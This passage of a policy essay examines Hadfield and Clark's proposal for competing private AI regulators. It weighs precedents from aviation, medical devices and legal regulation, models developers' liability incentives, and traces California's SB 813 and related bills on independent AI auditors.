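Clark and Hadfield conclude from the Boeing case that regulators should be independent of the companies they regulate and that government needs enough money to oversee those regulators. The case provides no evidence about competition between regulators, because Boeing's certifiers were its own employees and had no rivals. Clark and Hadfield imagine a manufacturer turning its safety team into an independent company overseen by the FAA. If Boeing did this, the team would no longer answer to Boeing's managers, but the new company would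 have very few aircraft makers to sell to, so it might be just as reluctant to displease Boeing.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. A manufacturer hires one private auditor, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the auditor's report, even where their requirements differ. The program's own assessors attend some audits to check the auditors' work. The program became fully operational in 2017, and by August 2018 it had 14 auditing organizations, some of them still on probation. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711.

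Clark and Hadfield argue that an auditor would find it harder to capture five governments than one, and would lose more if it lost its authorization. They thought it was too early to say how well the program worked. The program's growth supports their claim that countries can share private auditors without first agreeing on identical rules, but it does not show that devices became safer. The auditors have much less freedom than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would. They check how a manufacturer manages quality, often against an ISO standard, and Hadfield and Clark object to relying on that kind of standard for AI.

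England and Wales have the system that most resembles a regulatory market. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, a public body called the Legal Services Board approves the organizations that regulate lawyers. It assesses these regulators against objectives set by Parliament, and can intervene in their work or seek to cancel their approval. Lawyers pay fees to their regulator, and there were nine regulators by 2019. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years of the reform, but the regulators changed little.

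Clark and Hadfield blame a lack of competition. Most regulators grew out of the old professional bodies, and each oversees people with a particular title, such as solicitor or barrister. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have to qualify for a different title, so hardly anyone switches. Clark and Hadfield think the Act's designers could have fixed this fairly easily if they had set out to create competing regulators.

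Since 2024 the board has dealt with serious failures by one of these regulators, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The law firm Axiom Ince stopped trading in October 2023 with about £60 million of its clients' money missing. Its owner also held several of the firm's compliance roles, according to the Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*. After an independent review, the board ordered the SRA in May 2025 to get better at spotting risks and protecting client money. It also publicly censured the SRA and set it performance targets over its handling of another firm, SSB Law. The City of London Law Society warned that the board's intervention could make the legal market less competitive, according to the Global Legal Post's *City lawyers raise ‘overregulation’ fears over LSB’s enforcement action against SRA*.

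Another failure followed at PM Law, a Sheffield group. Rose (2026), in *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law*, reports that the SRA had chances to act long before the group collapsed but did not put together the information it held. The SRA's compensation fund will pay PM Law's clients £30 million, according to Legal Futures' *Revealed* (2026). Consultants found that the SRA had completed 48 of the 60 steps in its plan to comply with the board's orders, but could not yet fully show that the changes worked in practice. In September 2026 the board announced further enforcement. By then, losses of client money at Axiom Ince and PM Law had reached around £100 million.

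Unlike the SEC before 2008, the board has used its powers. But cancelling the SRA's approval would leave solicitors without a regulator, so that threat is hard to believe. This is a reason to have several private regulators, but competition would not necessarily have saved the missing money, because the owner of a firm like Axiom Ince would have had strong reason to look for the regulator least likely to ask questions.

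### How far the results carry over to AI

In all six industries, whoever needs to pass the inspection pays for it, but none of them has a complete regulatory market.

| Industry | Is the inspector independent? | Can the payer choose the inspector? | Does government hold the inspector to an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Yes | Partly | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Yes, from its own staff | No |
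| Medical devices | Yes | Yes | No, mainly to audit procedures |
| Lawyers in England and Wales | Formally | Rarely in practice | Yes, to broad objectives |
| New York car inspections | Yes, but most sell repairs | Yes | No, to a prescribed test |
| Gujarat audits before the reform | Yes | Yes | No, to prescribed measurements |

Of these cases, only the legal system judges its regulators against broad public goals, and its lawyers can rarely switch regulators. So no case shows whether making licenses depend on results would stop competing regulators from becoming lenient. Hadfield and Clark can fairly say that nobody has tried their design, but so they also have no example of it working.

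The incentive behind these effects will probably carry over to AI, but their sizes will not. A New York garage that failed a car risked losing one driver out of many, while a private regulator that failed a frontier model might lose half its income. But a handful of developers is also easier to watch. A government could have a second team repeat every important test of a few frontier models, whereas New York could not repeat millions of car inspections a year.

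How much that would help with AI depends on the type of harm. Researchers could detect leniency in these industries because they could compare the inspector's report with later evidence, such as a default or a second pollution reading. Some AI harms leave similar evidence. Crashes provide evidence about the safety of self-driving cars, and a second tester can check whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Gujarat's combination of assigned auditors, repeat tests and pay for accuracy is a reasonable model for these harms.

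Other harms might never appear in any record. Someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejects may not know that the system made a mistake, or even that the employer used one. For catastrophic misuse, a second red team could catch a regulator that skipped its tests or invented the results, but both teams might miss the same weakness. Gujarat's engineers measured pollution directly, whereas a second red team would only repeat an imperfect test of what attackers might do. The second team should also come unannounced. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditors would visit, but the engineers came without warning.

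## From required licensing to liability protection: the proposal in law

Hadfield and Clark proposed requiring AI companies to buy regulation from a private regulator. The American bills that grew out of their idea made certification voluntary, and the early ones offered companies protection from lawsuits in return for getting certified. California enacted one of these bills, SB 813, in September 2026, after legislators had removed that protection.

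One attraction of rewarding developers for accepting outside oversight is that legislators have found it hard to require it. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the final law did not. A 2025 law on companion chatbots also lost its audit requirement before it passed. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

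### How a certificate would work in a lawsuit

Suppose a state has approved several private certifiers. A developer hires one, which tests and certifies the developer's model. Later the model contributes to an injury, and the injured person sues the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The developer replies that its model held a valid certificate at the time.

How much a certificate protects the developer depends on the statute. If the certificate is a complete defense, the developer wins even if it was careless. If it creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes the developer was careful until the injured person produces evidence to the contrary. In the weakest version, the certificate is just one piece of evidence. SB 813 moved from the strongest version to the weakest in about a year and a half.

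A presumption that contrary evidence can overturn may add little legal protection, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It could still sway a jury or discourage lawyers from taking a case.

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of a $50 million judgment, an expected cost of $1 million. If a certificate cuts that cost by 60%, to $400,000, it is worth up to $600,000 to the developer. Because every certificate gives the same protection, the developer gains most from the least demanding certifier that qualifies.

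Suppose a safety measure costing $300,000 would cut the chance of the judgment from 2% to 1%. A strict certifier requires the measure and a lenient one does not. The developer's costs, excluding the certifier's fee, are as follows.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost of judgments | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no measure | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| No certificate, with the measure | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
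| Lenient certifier, no measure | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Strict certifier, with the measure | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

Without a certificate, the developer would adopt the measure, because it saves $500,000 in expected judgments. With a certificate, the measure saves only $200,000, so the developer skips it and hires the lenient certifier. The injury is then as likely as if the developer had done nothing, and injured people bear $600,000 of the expected loss. The developer could still choose the strict certifier if customers' trust in its certificate brought in at least $100,000 more in profit.

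### From the paper to a bill

In April 2024 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield used to direct, brought together 33 experts to work out how to put regulatory markets into practice. They came from government, big technology companies, AI assurance firms, nonprofits and universities, according to The Hill Times' *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025). The workshop's report concluded that the foundations were in place, as the institute explains in *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* But governments still needed clear goals and more technical expertise, and someone had to build licensing and insurance systems and test them in pilot projects.

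The institute also pointed to TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company that had worked with the firm Armilla AI on an outside evaluation of its customer service tool. This shows that companies will sometimes pay for testing, but it is weak evidence for a regulatory market because TELUS had no duty to hire a licensed regulator and could choose what to have tested.

The institute's summary mentions insurance but no safe harbor. People connected with Fathom, which Hadfield advises, developed that part of the idea. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman had earlier overseen the introduction of Colorado's rules for legal cannabis. In *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with him and Hadfield, Freedman credits Hadfield with much of "the heart of this idea" and also names Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom.

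Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls Hadfield and Clark's paper one of his largest sources of inspiration. He keeps their competing licensed regulators and their hope that these regulators will invent new tools, but he makes the system voluntary. A developer that opts in is fully protected from tort suits (claims for compensation) over other people's misuse of its models. It loses that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection never covers harm from the developer's own use of a model.

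Ball also suggests that lawmakers could set numerical targets for outcomes later, once they have data on real harms. This may be a bigger departure from Hadfield and Clark's proposal than making the system voluntary, because a government without targets can judge private regulators only by their methods and conduct.

SB 813 already offered a broader protection in March 2025, a month before Ball's paper, so the paper was probably not the bill's source. The two seem to have developed in parallel at Fathom, which sponsored the bill.

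Fathom calls its private regulators independent verification organizations, or IVOs. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman present them as a form of regulatory market for risks such as biological weapons and self-harm. They argue that only government can set baselines that apply to everyone, since voluntary standards bind only those who opt in. For the near term, though, they rely on developers to volunteer for verification. A developer might do so to strengthen its position in court, get cheaper insurance, or sell to customers who require it. Hadfield and Freedman cite a bill in Ohio that would give verified developers a presumption of reasonable care.

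### The dispute over protection from lawsuits

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have approved private certifiers, which the bill then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Certification would have been a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813* (2025), called this "civil immunity" and gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. In that example, if one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

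The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom had estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. If that estimate was right, California would have started with very little of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

Ball's main argument for protection is that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards for frontier AI. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order the cases arrived, and one bad ruling could set American developers back by months. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, replied that courts routinely decide what counts as reasonable care, and that a company could already point to its compliance with a certifier's standards if those standards were good. This seems right, although a jury would still have to decide whether the standards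 were good.

Ball adds that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays people from a fund, and Ball's proposal doesn't include one, so a person harmed by someone's misuse of a certified model would get nothing from the developer.

Ball also points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He argues that AI will be a similar platform for nearly everything people do, and that no company can pay for every misuse of it. This is his best argument, and it is hard to see where a developer's responsibility for misuse should end. But Ball also says that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Companies in those industries had no choice about being regulated, so they are a better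 precedent for Hadfield and Clark's compulsory system than for an optional one.

Opponents worried most about how developers would behave once certified. The Judiciary Committee expected them to do the minimum needed to keep their certificates and to stop looking for new dangers. Freedman makes the same complaint about government rules, saying that companies hand them to a compliance department while the rest of the business carries on as before. A certifier could counter this by updating its requirements often, but a developer that disliked the updates could switch to a certifier that made fewer.

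The committee thought competition for clients would push certifiers to lower their standards. Ball's answer is to make a lenient regulator's clients share the consequences. If the government revokes a regulator's license, every developer that regulator certified loses its liability protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

In the example above, the lenient certifier saves the developer $100,000, and losing protection would cost it $600,000. The developer would therefore reject the lenient certifier only if it thought the chance of revocation was more than one in six. New York's car inspection stations faced a far lower risk. Ball's penalty could also make revocation less likely, because a government might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI developers to lawsuits at once over what one of them had done.

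Ball offers weaker alternatives in which full protection would stop at a threshold such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, a certificate would give either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would preserve lawsuits over the largest disasters, where a mistaken certificate would do the most harm.

A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed any liability shield. It thought the best option was to require AI developers to accept regulation, as other makers of dangerous products must. On this point the coalition was closer to Hadfield and Clark's paper than the bill was, but it also objected to handing government's regulatory authority to private bodies.

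The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. In the committee's example, the self-driving car company would have lost its protection, and the pedestrian's family could have rebutted the presumption protecting the developer. The appropriations committee then held the bill, The Dispatch reported, and it made no more progress that year.

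### What California enacted

McNerney's January 2026 version dropped the presumption. A new state commission would approve the private bodies, now called IVOs. Each applicant would have to propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, ways to measure it, and numerical targets. The commission could accept or reject this plan but not change it. Private bodies would thus have drafted the decisions that Hadfield and Clark want government to make. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

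Removing the protection changed who opposed the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group that had also opposed the 2025 version, now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By July, only business groups were registered as opponents. The Consumer Attorneys and the coalition's members were no longer listed, which suggests that their main objection had been to the liability shield.

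The version before the Assembly that summer came closer to Hadfield and Clark's division of labor. The commission would write a minimum standard and an advanced one, and auditors would apply them. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, supported the bill, describing it as a system in which the state "sets desired public-interest outcomes" and independent experts check whether AI systems achieve them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for every field from health care to transportation. Legislators later removed the commission and its standards, so Omidyar's description does not fit the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026.

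That law, chapter 179 of the year's statutes, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The bill's successive versions, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), compare with the original proposal as follows.

| | Hadfield and Clark | SB 813, May 2025 | SB 813, January 2026 | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies use a private body? | Yes | No | No | No |
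| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Government | The certifier proposes, the attorney general approves | The IVO proposes, the commission approves | The law sets no level |
| What can the private body do? | Write rules, monitor and fine | Certify and decertify | Certify and decertify | Audit |
| Is a bad result a listed reason to end its license? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is the effect in a lawsuit? | None needed to attract clients | Presumption of reasonable care | None | An audit is relevant evidence |

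The enacted law states that no company has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could do something close to this anyway.

The law also does not set required outcomes. It defines an audit as a check on the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An auditor could therefore find a company's procedures adequate without showing that its products are safe. Hadfield and Clark make the same criticism of the ISO standard for AI management. To identify suitable standards, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

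The rules on conflicts of interest are stronger. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. It must also be free of the company's control and report each year on changes to its funding. These rules would stop a company from paying extra for a favorable report, but the company could still hire a different IVO next time. Gujarat removed that pressure on auditors by assigning them to plants.

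The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. It has to consider misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and failures to follow appropriate standards. The January version also let the commission act if a model the IVO had verified caused serious harm, or if new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete, but the final list omits both reasons. The agency could perhaps still act on them by questioning the IVO's competence, but no rule makes an IVO's designation depend on its results.

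McNerney had planned SB 813 to work alongside AB 1405, a bill to create a public registry of AI auditors and set minimum standards for their work. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final version dropped that condition.

California has created an official status for AI auditors but given companies little reason to hire them. Insurers and large customers could give them one by requiring an IVO's report, as Hadfield and Freedman hope. Otherwise, the law may have little effect until another law requires audits. The official status would then help answer an objection from business groups, which have opposed audit requirements partly by arguing that nobody has established who is qualified to do the work.

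### Other plans for outside evaluators

Some proposals would make outside review mandatory. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and would let a federal center revoke IVOs' licenses. Of these bills, it comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's design, but the IVOs would judge whether a developer's own safety framework was adequate, not whether the developer met an outcome set by government. The Illinois legislature has also passed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

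The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That is a year before California's criteria are due. But the accord's minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors will start work without those standards to check against.

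Anthropic, where Clark works, has called for compulsory evaluation but has become less definite about licensing. In June 2026 it proposed that the law require frontier developers to hire independent evaluators, and that government explore licensing the evaluators and paying them from pooled funds. By October it was circulating a draft federal bill that would not require evaluators to have a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Companies could then choose a lenient evaluator, and government could not stop this by revoking the evaluator's license.
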